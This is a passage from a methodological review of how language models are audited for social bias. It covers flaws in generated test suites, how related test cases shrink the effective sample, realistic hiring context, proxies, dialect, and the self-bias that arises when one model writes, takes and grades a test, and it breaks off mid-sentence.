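| Base sentences | Sentences that connect a group with a listed stereotype | 928 |
| New words | For each base sentence, two versions with synonyms and two with the opposite sentiment | 3,575 |
| New grammar | A longer, rearranged version of each base sentence | 873 |
| New topics | Sentences about other stereotypes of the same group | 522 |

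The researchers added versions with the opposite sentiment because at least 78% of the base sentences were positive. After each stage, the generator rewrote every sentence for the other groups. The program discarded any sentence that stayed the same, since it had never mentioned the group. Two of the researchers then read the remaining cases and removed another 635.

In *GenFair*, Srinivasan and Abdel (2025) also seek more variety, but with rules instead of a language model. They fill 15 hand-written templates to make 3,000 questions. A program then replaces one characteristic with another (Hispanic with Asian), strengthens it ("financial hardship" becomes "severe financial hardship") or pushes it to an extreme (a senior engineer becomes a beginner). This produces 37,000 questions, of which they use the first 7,000.

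GenFair scores the answers by metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique for cases where nobody knows the right output. The tester asks two related questions and checks whether the answers have the expected relationship. In GenFair, the second question changes or removes some of the person's characteristics. The two answers should have the same tone, such as happy, sad or angry, and a change of tone counts as a fault. With GPT-4 as the target model, GenFair found faults in 73% of pairs, plain templates in 54%, and ASTRAEA, an older method that builds sentences from grammar rules, in 39%.

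SynthBias, the most careful of the three suites, comes from *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) by Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple. Like Winogender, it tests pronoun resolution. In "The CEO praised the baker for her amazing pastries", "her" refers to the baker, and a fair model should be just as sure of this if "her" becomes "his".

GPT-4o wrote the sentences. Each prompt gave it one occupation that employs mostly men and one that employs mostly women, three good and three bad examples, and rules such as using the pronoun only once. After automatic filtering, 20,178 sentences went to human raters who had passed an entrance test. The team kept a sentence only if about three-quarters of its raters found it coherent and agreed on whom the pronoun could mean. That left 15,878 sentences. The team then added a copy of each with only the pronoun changed, which doubled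 the set to 31,756.

### Whether diversity scores and failure counts show validity

All three papers offer diversity scores as evidence of quality, but several of these scores measure something other than diversity. SynthBias is ten times the size of WinoBias but has only 2.6 times as many different words. Wang and colleagues also treat the larger standard deviation of SynthBias's word frequencies, 1,122 against 142, as a point in its favour. But pasting ten copies of WinoBias into one file would raise its standard deviation tenfold without adding any variety.

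The spread of distances between sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent meaning, would not change in this way. It barely moved, from 0.082 to 0.085. The generator also reused material from its prompt. One example in the prompt has a driver or a teacher telling "a funny story", and in the paper's random sample of finished sentences, a baker or a janitor tells one over coffee.

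Kardkovács and colleagues infer greater variety partly from sentence length, which averages 22 words in BTC-SAM and 7 in the Equity Evaluation Corpus, but long sentences can be as repetitive as short ones. GenFair scores higher than plain templates on measures of variety in grammar and meaning. Its sentences are also less fluent, with a perplexity of 291 against 116 (perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text). Clumsy wording can itself make sentences differ more, so a suite's diversity score can rise because its sentences are worse. Even a sound score would measure only how much the test cases differ from one another, not whether they cover the ways in which real cases differ.

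Failure counts have a more serious problem. Kardkovács and colleagues ran four suites on the same 14 sentiment models and took a higher share of failures to mean a more effective suite. A dash means the suite has no such cases.

| Suite | Who wrote it | Different words | Failures, gender | Failures, race | Failures, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity Evaluation Corpus | Researchers, as templates | 135 | 4.7% | 7.2% | – |
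| CrowS-Pairs | Crowd workers | 2,971 | 13.4% | 12.9% | 12.2% |
| BiasTestGPT | ChatGPT | 4,077 | 5% | 5% | – |
| BTC-SAM | GPT-3.5 | 5,693 | 5.8% | 11.2% | 17.0% |

CrowS-Pairs, which Blodgett and colleagues had criticised, finds the most "bias" in five of the seven categories in the full comparison. If finding more "bias" made a benchmark better, the flaws in CrowS-Pairs would count as strengths.

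A simple sum shows how this can happen. Let v be the share of cases in which only the group changes, p the failure rate on those cases, and q the failure rate on the flawed ones. The suite then reports

failure rate = v × p + (1 − v) × q.

Suppose a model fails 6% of the sound cases in each of two test suites. The first suite has no flawed cases, so the overall failure rate is 6%. In the second, a fifth of the cases are flawed and the model fails 40% of those, which raises the overall rate to 12.8%. The worse suite therefore makes the same model appear about twice as biased.

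BTC-SAM contains flawed cases of this kind. In one case, which at least two sentiment models failed, a blind student makes "tactile" paintings and an autistic student makes "vibrant" ones. "Vibrant" is a compliment, so a good sentiment model should score the second sentence higher. The generator changed the adjective to match the disability, much as GPT-4o mini changed the years of experience to match the name on a résumé.

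The scoring rule also raises BTC-SAM's figures. A case fails if any two of its versions get clearly different scores. CrowS-Pairs has two versions per case, which allow one comparison, while BTC-SAM has four on average, which allow six. If each comparison had a 3% chance of failing by accident, independently of the others, a case with two versions would fail 3% of the time and a case with four about 17%. In the gender category, where every suite has only two versions per case, BTC-SAM's failure rate of 5.8% is close to the old templates' 4.7%, even though BTC-SAM's vocabulary is 42 times as large.

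GenFair's 73% is even harder to interpret, because many of its paired questions ought to get different answers. One type of pair describes a male nurse who is recognised for exceptional care and a female nurse who is not, so the tone of the answers should differ. In the paper's worked example, a female beginner becomes a male senior engineer, who needs different career advice whatever his sex. Srinivasan and Abdel also do not report how often the tone changes when a question is reworded and the person stays the same. Without that baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 73% is bias. Zheng and colleagues point out that a failed test of this kind may be a false alarm or ordinary random variation.

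Researchers disagree about what it means when rewording a test changes its result. BTC-SAM's sentence about a man or woman who "immersed himself/herself in coding" produced no difference between the sexes, but a rearranged version did. Kardkovács and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing reveals hidden bias, while Seshadri and colleagues concluded from the same kind of result that the measurement was unreliable. The second reading seems safer when a test has a cut-off, as BTC-SAM's does at a score difference of 0.2. A pair that moves from 0.19 to 0.21 is counted as a new failure, although the model treats the two people almost exactly as before. Counting only new failures also leaves out the rewordings that make a failure disappear. Averaging the difference over all the wordings avoids both problems.

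Better test cases can find more real bias, so a high failure count isn't evidence against a suite either. To check whether the failures come from bias or artefacts, the auditor can drop the pairs in which independent readers find a difference besides the group. If the failures remain, artefacts are a less likely cause.

### Why many similar cases carry little information

A thousand test cases generated from the same few templates provide less evidence than a thousand independent cases, so large generated suites seem more precise than they are. A template that exaggerates the disparity will probably do so for every name inserted into it.

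Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Suppose a suite has n cases, with m cases from each template. Let r be the correlation between the disparities of two cases from the same template, and σ² the variance of the disparity from case to case. The average over one template then has variance

σ² × (1 + (m − 1) r) / m.

The suite has n / m templates. If they are independent of each other, averaging over them divides the variance by n / m, which gives

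σ² × (1 + (m − 1) r) / n.

With fully independent cases it would be σ² / n. The suite is therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent cases, its *effective sample size*. For 1,000 cases from 20 templates, m is 50. If r is 0.3, the effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64.

| Templates | Cases per template | Total cases | Effective sample size (r = 0.3) |
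|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Filling the same 20 templates with ten times as many names barely increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed 20 / 0.3, or about 67, however many names are used. Writing more templates increases it substantially.

This difference can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose the disparity averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 30 points across cases. An auditor who treats the 1,000 cases as independent gets a 95% interval of about 3.1 to 6.9 points and reports a clear bias. With 64 effective cases, the interval is about −2.4 to 12.4 points, which includes zero.

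The formula assumes that every template produces the same number of cases, but real suites can be very uneven. In the toxicity test that Seshadri and colleagues examined, one of the five templates supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 cases, so the other four hardly affected the total. GenFair may have a similar problem. If its program worked through the 15 templates in order and made the same number of questions from each, the first 7,000 of its 37,000 questions came from only three templates.

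Groups of related cases are harder to identify in generated text, because there may be no template to count. In BTC-SAM, the natural way to group cases is by base sentence. The 928 base sentences and their rewordings make up 5,376 of the 5,898 cases. If r is 0.3, they would provide about as much information as 2,200 independent cases. The true figure is probably lower, because many base sentences share a stereotype and all come from the same generator, whose texts tend to resemble each other.

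Occupations can form groups as well. Selvam and colleagues rebuilt a test 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. The ranking of several models depended heavily on which occupations were in the sample.

### What to report

An auditor should publish the disparity for each template, or for each base sentence if there are no templates, next to the overall figure. An average of 2 points across 20 templates could mean 2 points in every template, or 40 points in one and none in the rest. The first pattern suggests a general bias, while the second is a reason to read that one template closely.

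The auditor should treat each template as a unit when calculating the interval around the average disparity. One simple method is to draw 20 templates at random from the 20, allowing repeats, and keep all the cases from each one drawn. The auditor records the average disparity, repeats the draw a few thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the averages. With so few templates, even this interval tends to be slightly too narrow. The regression that Tamkin and colleagues used for their 70 questions serves the same purpose.

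The auditor should also have a second model paraphrase the suite and then run the audit again. Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families to write tests and to judge the answers, and the same reasoning applies to paraphrasing. The second model should reword each test before the names are filled in, so that the two versions being compared still differ only in the name.

A disparity that stays about the same after paraphrasing probably doesn't come from the first generator's phrasing, though it may still come from the facts in the cases, which paraphrasing doesn't change. If the disparity drops from 5 points to 1, the auditor should report both figures, because there is no reason to treat one wording as more correct than the other.

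## Realistic context and indirect signs of group membership

Paraphrasing a test case changes its wording but adds no detail to the situation. A typical generated case describes one person in a paragraph and asks for a yes-or-no answer. A language model that screens applicants for a real employer receives the employer's instructions, a description of the company and a long résumé with many irrelevant details. Several good applicants usually compete for each job. Few of them state their race, so the model can infer it only from a name or a *proxy*, a detail such as a college, hobby or dialect that suggests group membership without stating it.

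### Adding the employer

Karvonen and Marks made two kinds of simple test that models already passed more realistic. One used generated scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' study. The other used up to 120 real résumés from information technology workers, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

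The realistic version added the employer's name and several paragraphs about company culture from the careers pages of firms such as Meta and General Motors. The table shows the results for four open models with Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model accepted more Black applicants than white ones.

| Model | Accepted, simple | Accepted, with Meta's text | Racial gap, simple | Racial gap, with Meta's text |
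|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 points | 11.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 points | 10.3 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |

Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all leading models in mid-2025, showed the same pattern, with racial gaps of about 1 point or less in the simple version and 7 to 9 points with Meta's text. The biases that emerged favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller, although GPT-4o favoured women by about 4 points even in the simple version. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference, and text from Palantir's careers page produced a bias in the same direction.

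A shortage of borderline cases in the simple version explains part of the increase, but not all of it. If Mistral's small preference had stayed the same in log odds, the gap at the lower acceptance rate would have been about 4 points, but it was 11.6. Gemma-3 12B had no preference for Black applicants in the simple version, so there was nothing for a stricter standard to magnify. The added text seems to have also made these models respond more strongly to the names.

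In some runs, the model was also told that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and that it should accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. This instruction had the clearest effect when the models had to write out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning and Meta's text, the average racial gaps for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o were between 0 and 4 points. Adding the instruction raised them to between 5 and 8 points, though GPT-4o's barely changed. The applicants did not actually compete, because the model judged each résumé separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still accepted more than half of them.

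Testing in one realistic context also can't replace testing in another. With General Motors' text and the top 10% rule, Mistral's gap was about 6 points, half its gap with Meta's text, while Gemma-2 27B's was about 5 points, more than double its gap with Meta's text.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government.

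### Real records in an unrealistic test

The same experiment suggests that using real résumés instead of generated ones is not enough to avoid these problems. Karvonen and Marks do not report the generated scenarios separately, but most of their acceptance rates for the simple version are exact multiples of 1/222. That is what 111 real résumés would produce if each appeared twice for every group, and 111 is the number left after the researchers dropped nine very long ones. So tests with real résumés also appeared to show almost no racial bias until the researchers added the employer's details.

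A test can also combine real records with an unrealistic marker. *HALF* (2025), a set of fairness tests for several uses of language models, includes 500 pairings of real job advertisements and anonymised résumés from a recruitment platform. It signals the group by adding a phrase such as "Arab female software engineer with..." to the start of the résumé. Few applicants introduce themselves this way, and a model may respond to the odd phrasing or treat it as a sign of a bias test.

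### Whether standard tests predict bias in use

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether a standard test of gender bias predicts how a model behaves in three realistic writing tasks outside hiring. The test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and records how likely the next word is to be male or female. In the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short profiles of imaginary users for product designers, and reading exercises for English learners.

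The study covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. For each occupation, let p(m) and p(f) be the shares of male and female results, and let p(s) and p(a) be the shares that match and contradict the occupation's usual sex. The three measures of bias are then averages over the occupations:

neutrality = average of |p(m) − p(f)|

skew = average of (p(m) − p(f))

stereotype = average of (p(s) − p(a)).

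A model that makes every character a man scores 1 on neutrality, 1 on skew and 0 on stereotype. A model that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man, and treats the other occupations the same way, scores 1, 0 and 1. (Despite its name, a high neutrality score means that the model is far from neutral.)

The researchers ran nine models on the writing tasks but could get word probabilities for only seven, all from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families. The table gives the rank correlation between those seven models' order on the standard test and their order on each task, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

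| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12, and in none of the nine comparisons did the standard test pick out the same model as least biased. This gives no reason to trust the standard test, but it doesn't prove the test useless. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. If the comparisons were independent, picking a model at random would also miss all nine times about a quarter of the time.

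Results on one writing task also barely predicted results on another, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. A test made realistic for one use may therefore be a poor guide to another. Lum and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks are only a step towards realism, since they wrote the prompts themselves and did not measure effects on any reader.

### Proxies for race, sex and income

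Karvonen and Marks also removed the names from their résumés and added one line listing membership of a college's alumni technology network. Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, signalled a Black applicant, while Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. With Meta's text in the prompt, the four open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by an average of 2.4 to 7.6 points.

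Colleges also differ in prestige, which could explain some of the gap. The researchers tried to separate race from prestige by intervening inside the models. Using the generated scenarios, they compared each model's internal activity on cases with Black and white markers and found a direction in that activity that tracked race. They then set the activity for every résumé to the midpoint along that direction. This cut the gaps in the college test to about 2 points or less, which suggests that most of the original effect came from inferred race. This is also a good use of generated cases, because the researchers found the mechanism with them and then tested it on real résumés.

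*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) studied hobbies, volunteering, school activities and languages as indirect signs of ethnicity and sex in Singapore. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a nameless résumé for each of 100 real job advertisements. The researchers then added details that local readers associate with Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men and women, such as volunteering at a mosque or baking pastries. From the full set of details, human readers could identify ethnicity perfectly and sex almost perfectly. Most of the language models could too, relying almost entirely on the listed languages to identify ethnicity.

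In one test, each of 18 models scored 41 versions of the same résumé, and only versions with the top score made the shortlist. The qualifications were identical, so all 41 should have tied, but each group reached the top score for only about 30% of jobs on average. A difference of one point out of 100 can therefore decide who gets an interview, even though it would look negligible in an audit of average scores. Versions with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did best, and those with details associated with Malay and Indian women generally did worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 6 or 7 points.

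Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 proxies on 220 real emergency visits. GPT-4o mini rated each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, given their age, sex, race, complaint and vital signs. Zhang then added a favourable or an unfavourable sentence about something that should not affect urgency, such as insurance, housing, local crime rates or the time of arrival. For three-quarters of the proxies, the two versions led to significantly different ratings. For others, both versions moved the rating in the same direction, so merely mentioning the subject had an effect.

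Arrival by ambulance shows how a proxy can produce a racial disparity even if the model ignores race. GPT-4o mini treated it as a sign of urgency. In the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance at the same level of urgency. If a proxy changes the rating by k on average, the disparity it creates between groups A and B is

k × (share of A with the proxy − share of B with the proxy).

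Suppose arriving by ambulance makes the rating 0.3 levels more urgent, and 60% of white patients and 40% of Black patients arrive that way. White patients' ratings will be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 levels more urgent on average than Black patients' ratings. A counterfactual pair that changes only the patient's race would show no disparity, because both versions arrive the same way. To find the effect, the auditor needs these two percentages from real records.

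The study is itself circular, because ChatGPT suggested some of the proxies and drafted all the sentences, and the target model came from the same company. Zhang reviewed the drafts and found that some contained medical information despite instructions to leave it out, and some of the final sentences still do. One mentions discharge from hospital within the past two weeks and another mentions a patient's fear of a partner, both of which a good nurse might take into account. The ambulance sentence also says that the patient had trouble finding transport, so it combines ambulance use with a delay. The three-quarters figure therefore reflects both bias and reasonable caution, in proportions that nobody has yet measured.

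### Names as markers

A name can also suggest a person's age and family background. The names in the 2004 hiring experiment suited young applicants at the time, but people born in the same years are now around 50. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put names from that experiment and a more recent one on profiles for entry-level jobs. This is not a problem if the Black and white names suggest the same age, but if naming fashions changed faster in one group, part of the measured racial gap is a response to age.

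Names can also suggest social class, which can produce a racial gap in an audit even when the target model ignores race. Suppose the model takes 2 points off the score of anyone whose name suggests a poor family. If 80% of the Black names and 30% of the white names in the suite suggest a poor family, the audit reports a racial gap of 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 1 point. If the auditor drew the names at random from real applicants, this gap would be a real disadvantage for Black applicants, although its cause is class. But if a generator picked the names, the 80% and the 30% may reflect only the generator's stereotypes of Black and white people.

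A generator asked for a name typical of a group is likely to offer a distinctive one. Many Black Americans have first names that are just as common among white Americans, and a test suite of distinctive names leaves them out. The generator may also reuse a handful of names, as the models that generated patients did. Birth records avoid both problems because they show how common each name is in each group and year. Some also include the mother's education, which lets an auditor choose names from richer and poorer families in both groups and see whether the racial gap stays the same.

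### Dialect

The way people write can also reveal their group, even when their name is removed. The usual method for studying this comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners judge the same message in two dialects. In the version for language models, the model reads tweets with the same meaning in standard American English and African American English, and describes the person who wrote them. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used this method in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* and found that language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English even when nobody mentioned race.

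Later models show the same prejudice. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) report that ten models all linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives relevant to housing, and that Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. Direct comparison may worsen the bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger bias when the model compares two texts than when it rates each one alone.

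These results point in the opposite direction from the name tests, in which recent models favoured Black applicants or showed no gap. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't prove that any one model shows both patterns. But an audit that signals race only through names could report a small advantage for Black applicants while the same system marks down those who write in dialect.

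Auditors would therefore like to test dialect at scale, and asking a generator to rewrite existing cases takes little effort. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared three small models with real speakers. The table shows how often some typical features appeared per 10,000 sentences when the models wrote tweets in the dialect. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "he be walking to school".

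| Feature | Real tweets | Gemma-2 27B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| Several negatives for one negation | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

Llama used "ain't" more than three times as often as real writers and habitual "be" a tenth as often. The models also tended to use such features with different subjects than people do. Any bias a target model showed on such text would be a response to a dialect that people don't actually speak.

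The researchers also asked the models to generate life stories from African Americans in particular cities. In a sample read by hand, the stories often included absent fathers, drug dealers on the corner, and escape through basketball or the army. If a generator adds these details along with the dialect, the paired texts differ in much more than dialect. The generated tweets did not have this problem with subject matter, so short texts about everyday topics may be safer.

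A different weakness of newer models is that they can use dialect features less often than real speakers do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini 100 excerpts from real conversations and asked for the next turn, without mentioning dialect. An automatic classifier found at least one of five dialect features in 5.0% to 7.5% of the generated turns and 14% of the real ones. With only 100 real turns, the true human rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 22%, but the models fall below even that range. Explicitly asking for the dialect is not an easy fix, since the researchers cite earlier work in which such requests increased stereotyping.

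The alternative is to hire speakers of the dialect, as Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) did for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. Thirteen speakers of African American English rewrote 1,216 questions in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Other speakers checked that the text sounded natural, and people who do not speak the dialect checked that the facts were unchanged. The questions have known answers, so scoring the responses requires no judge. GPT-4o's score fell from 83.2% to 71.6%, and the average across all the models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. The scores fell by less when the researchers used fixed rules to insert dialect features into the standard questions, so a synthetic version would have understated how poorly the models work for these speakers.

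### Control and realism

Gao and colleagues defend simple cases, in which only the name differs, arguing that such cases isolate the cause. They ran 24,024 pairs on each of 14 models, enough to detect gaps below half a point. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

This defence holds when the question is whether a model responds to a name at all. If well-matched pairs show a clear difference, the model does respond, however artificial the cases are. The defence doesn't hold when an auditor finds no difference in the simple test and concludes that the model is fair. Gao and colleagues found no gap for GPT-5.4 mini, but their prompt gave only the firm, job title, location and date of each vacancy. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair with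 little context.

Test cases can often be made more realistic without losing control over what differs between them. Karvonen and Marks put the same text about Meta into both halves of every pair, so the name was the only difference. Putting both names on every résumé also solves the problem raised by Gao and colleagues that real résumés differ in education and experience.

An auditor cannot change a proxy such as a college, a hobby or a dialect without changing something else that a reader might reasonably care about. In Tan and colleagues' study, membership of a robotics club suggests that someone is a boy, but it also suggests technical interest. They describe their results as a measure of how vulnerable the models are to strong cues, not as an estimate of real discrimination.

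Narrowing the proxy can restore some control. Tan and colleagues ran a further test with four models, changing only the listed language, for jobs that required no particular language. The version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four. This makes it less likely that useful hobbies explain the main result, though a recruiter in Singapore might still value Mandarin as a skill.

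To test the effect of realistic context, the auditor can start with bare pairs and add the employer's text, the selection rule and the request for reasoning to both halves of each pair, separately and in combination. Testing combinations matters because the effects don't simply add up. In the experiment with Meta's text, asking for reasoning reduced the racial gap, but the top 10% rule largely restored it for two of the three models.

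## When one model writes the test, takes it and grades it

Even if an auditor puts an employer's text into every pair, one model can still write the pairs, answer them and grade the answers. Without a measure of self-bias, a good result for that model is as hard to interpret as GPT-4o mini's was in the study by Parziale and colleagues. Two 2025 studies provide such a measure, one using exam questions and the other translation, though neither concerns social bias.

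### Self-bias on exam questions

A model may score well on its own test simply because the test is easy. To allow for this, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models on the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test.

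Suppose a model gets 70% on a human-written test, and the reference models also average 70%. Its relative score is 1. On a test it wrote itself, the model gets 66% and the reference models average 60%, so its relative score rises to 1.1. Its self-bias is 0.1, even though its accuracy fell.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test. Their self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models score 60% on average, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points.

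The human-written tests were also an imperfect baseline, because a statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had seen the mathematics questions in training and four had seen the language questions. This exposure raises a model's score on the human-written test and makes its self-bias look smaller than it is. The errors cancel in the average across the seven models, because each model was scored relative to the same seven, so their relative scores on any one test must average 1.

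Yuan and colleagues then looked for the causes by changing one part of the test at a time.

| Cause | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, with the model's own answers as the key | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Choice of topics | The model's questions, with another party rewording and answering them | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
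| Writing style | Human questions in the model's wording | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

The three parts add up to more than the total self-bias, so they overlap, and the percentages are shares of their sum. The figures for topics are the least certain because OpenAI's o3-mini replaced human annotators, who would have cost too much, and two of the seven generators also came from OpenAI.

The answer key matters most because a model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and then gets the mark. Yuan and colleagues also prove that this must happen on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. The chance that a model agrees with its own key, averaged over T models, exceeds the chance that it agrees with the key of a model picked at random by

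(1 / 2T²) × the sum of (p_i(y) − p_j(y))² over all models i and j and all answers y.

A sum of squares is never negative, but it is zero when all the models give the same answers, right or wrong. If every model makes the same error, none of them has an advantage on its own test, and they all pass.

### Self-bias in translation

Translations have no single correct answer, so somebody has to grade them. In a study led from Google, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages that the models know less well: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the author of each text graded the translations. The researchers turned the grades into ranks, where 1 is best, and calculated

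self-bias = the rank a model gives itself − the average rank its peers give it.

A negative value means that the model favours itself.

| Translator | Rank on Gemini's test | Rank on GPT-4.1's test | Rank on Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Each of the three models ranked itself first on its own test. Claude came last on the tests written by the other two models. A model's rank on the other two models' tests is only a proxy for its true rank, since those models may have biases of their own.

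To separate the effect of writing the tests from the effect of grading them, the team graded the generated tests with an independent translation metric. They also had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the answers | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes and grades | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

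Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test and the bias from grading it compound. Self-grading added to the bias from writing in all three models. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves at least as much when they only graded as when they did both, so only Claude's figures clearly show the two biases adding up. This comparison is rough because the grading-only condition used different texts. Still, in every column, grading produces more self-bias than writing. This fits the result from the exam questions, where the answer key mattered more than topics or style.

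A model may benefit from being the only one to write the test texts because its texts resemble one another. The researchers compared each text with the five most similar ones in a set and scored the similarity from 0 to 100 based on shared strings of characters. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts averaged 37.8 against its own other texts and about 32 against those of the other two models, although the prompts had asked for different topics and styles. Gemini repeated the same phrases over and over in 22% of its texts, and it removed this repetition in translation slightly more often than the other models did.

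Self-bias was much weaker when the models translated out of English, with values between −0.15 and 0.14. Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended chatbot questions, where Gemini's self-bias was −0.02 in English and −0.39 in Bemba, and Claude's was 0.01 and −0.18. They describe self-bias in English as near zero, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself about as much in English (−0.21) as in Bemba (−0.22). Self-bias is therefore probably a smaller problem for audits in English, but auditors can't assume there is none.

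Other researchers have found little or no such effect. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) compares each model family's accuracy on a reasoning test from its own family with other families' accuracy on the same test. The differences were −0.5 for GPT, −0.2 for Gemini and 2.0 for Claude, which the paper counts as close to zero. However, this measure doesn't adjust for each family's overall ability, so a weak family with a large advantage on its own test would also score near zero.

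*RankJudge* (2026) has a better design. It tests how well 21 models judge pairs of conversations, using one set generated by GPT-5.5 and another by Claude Opus 4.7. The generating model had an advantage each time, but the other models' ranks barely changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in both versions. Self-bias therefore seems to affect mainly the generating model's own score.

### What carries over to bias audits

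Exam questions and translations have better and worse answers, but many bias questions have no answer key, so we can only infer how far these results apply to bias audits.

Some audits, such as the one by Tamkin and colleagues, need neither an answer key nor a judge, so they avoid the largest source of self-bias on exam questions. The effect of writing style should also mostly cancel, because the same generator writes both halves of a counterfactual pair and the audit measures only the difference in results between them. It would not cancel if the generator wrote about one group in a more familiar style than the other. The choice of topics is still a problem, because a model may leave out the situations in which it treats people unequally.

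When an audit uses a judge model, the judge's verdict replaces the answer key. The equivalent of an error in the key is then a mistaken assumption about what counts as biased, shared by the judge and the target model. For example, the target might advise men to negotiate firmly and women to negotiate warmly. The judge will pass these answers if it classifies the difference as sensible tailoring, which is more likely if the judge and the target are the same model.

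Self-bias is a relative measure and mainly distorts comparisons between models. But many auditors want to know whether one particular model is biased, and an error that all models share is just as harmful for that purpose.

Measuring self-bias directly in an audit takes at least two models that each write a suite and take both suites. The disparities might be:

| Target model | Suite written by A | Suite written by B |
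|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 points | 5 points |
| Model B | 6 points | 5 points |

Model A's disparity is 3 points smaller on its own suite than on B's, and model B's is 1 point smaller on its own suite than on A's, so their combined advantage on their own suites is 4 points. Adding the two differences cancels out any tendency of one suite to produce larger disparities for both models. But if both suites left out the cases in which older applicants do worst, all four disparities would be too small and the calculation would still give 4.

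### Direct tests in bias audits

*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Its benchmark, CAB, has 407 open-ended questions on sex, race and religion. One asks for an email proposing how three co-founders should split their company's shares. In one example, Grok 4 suggested 40% for a male user and an equal third for a female user.

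GPT-5 mini wrote all the questions and judged all the answers. For each question, a target model answered three times per group, and GPT-5 mini rated the difference between the groups from 1 (no bias) to 5 (strong bias). The final score was

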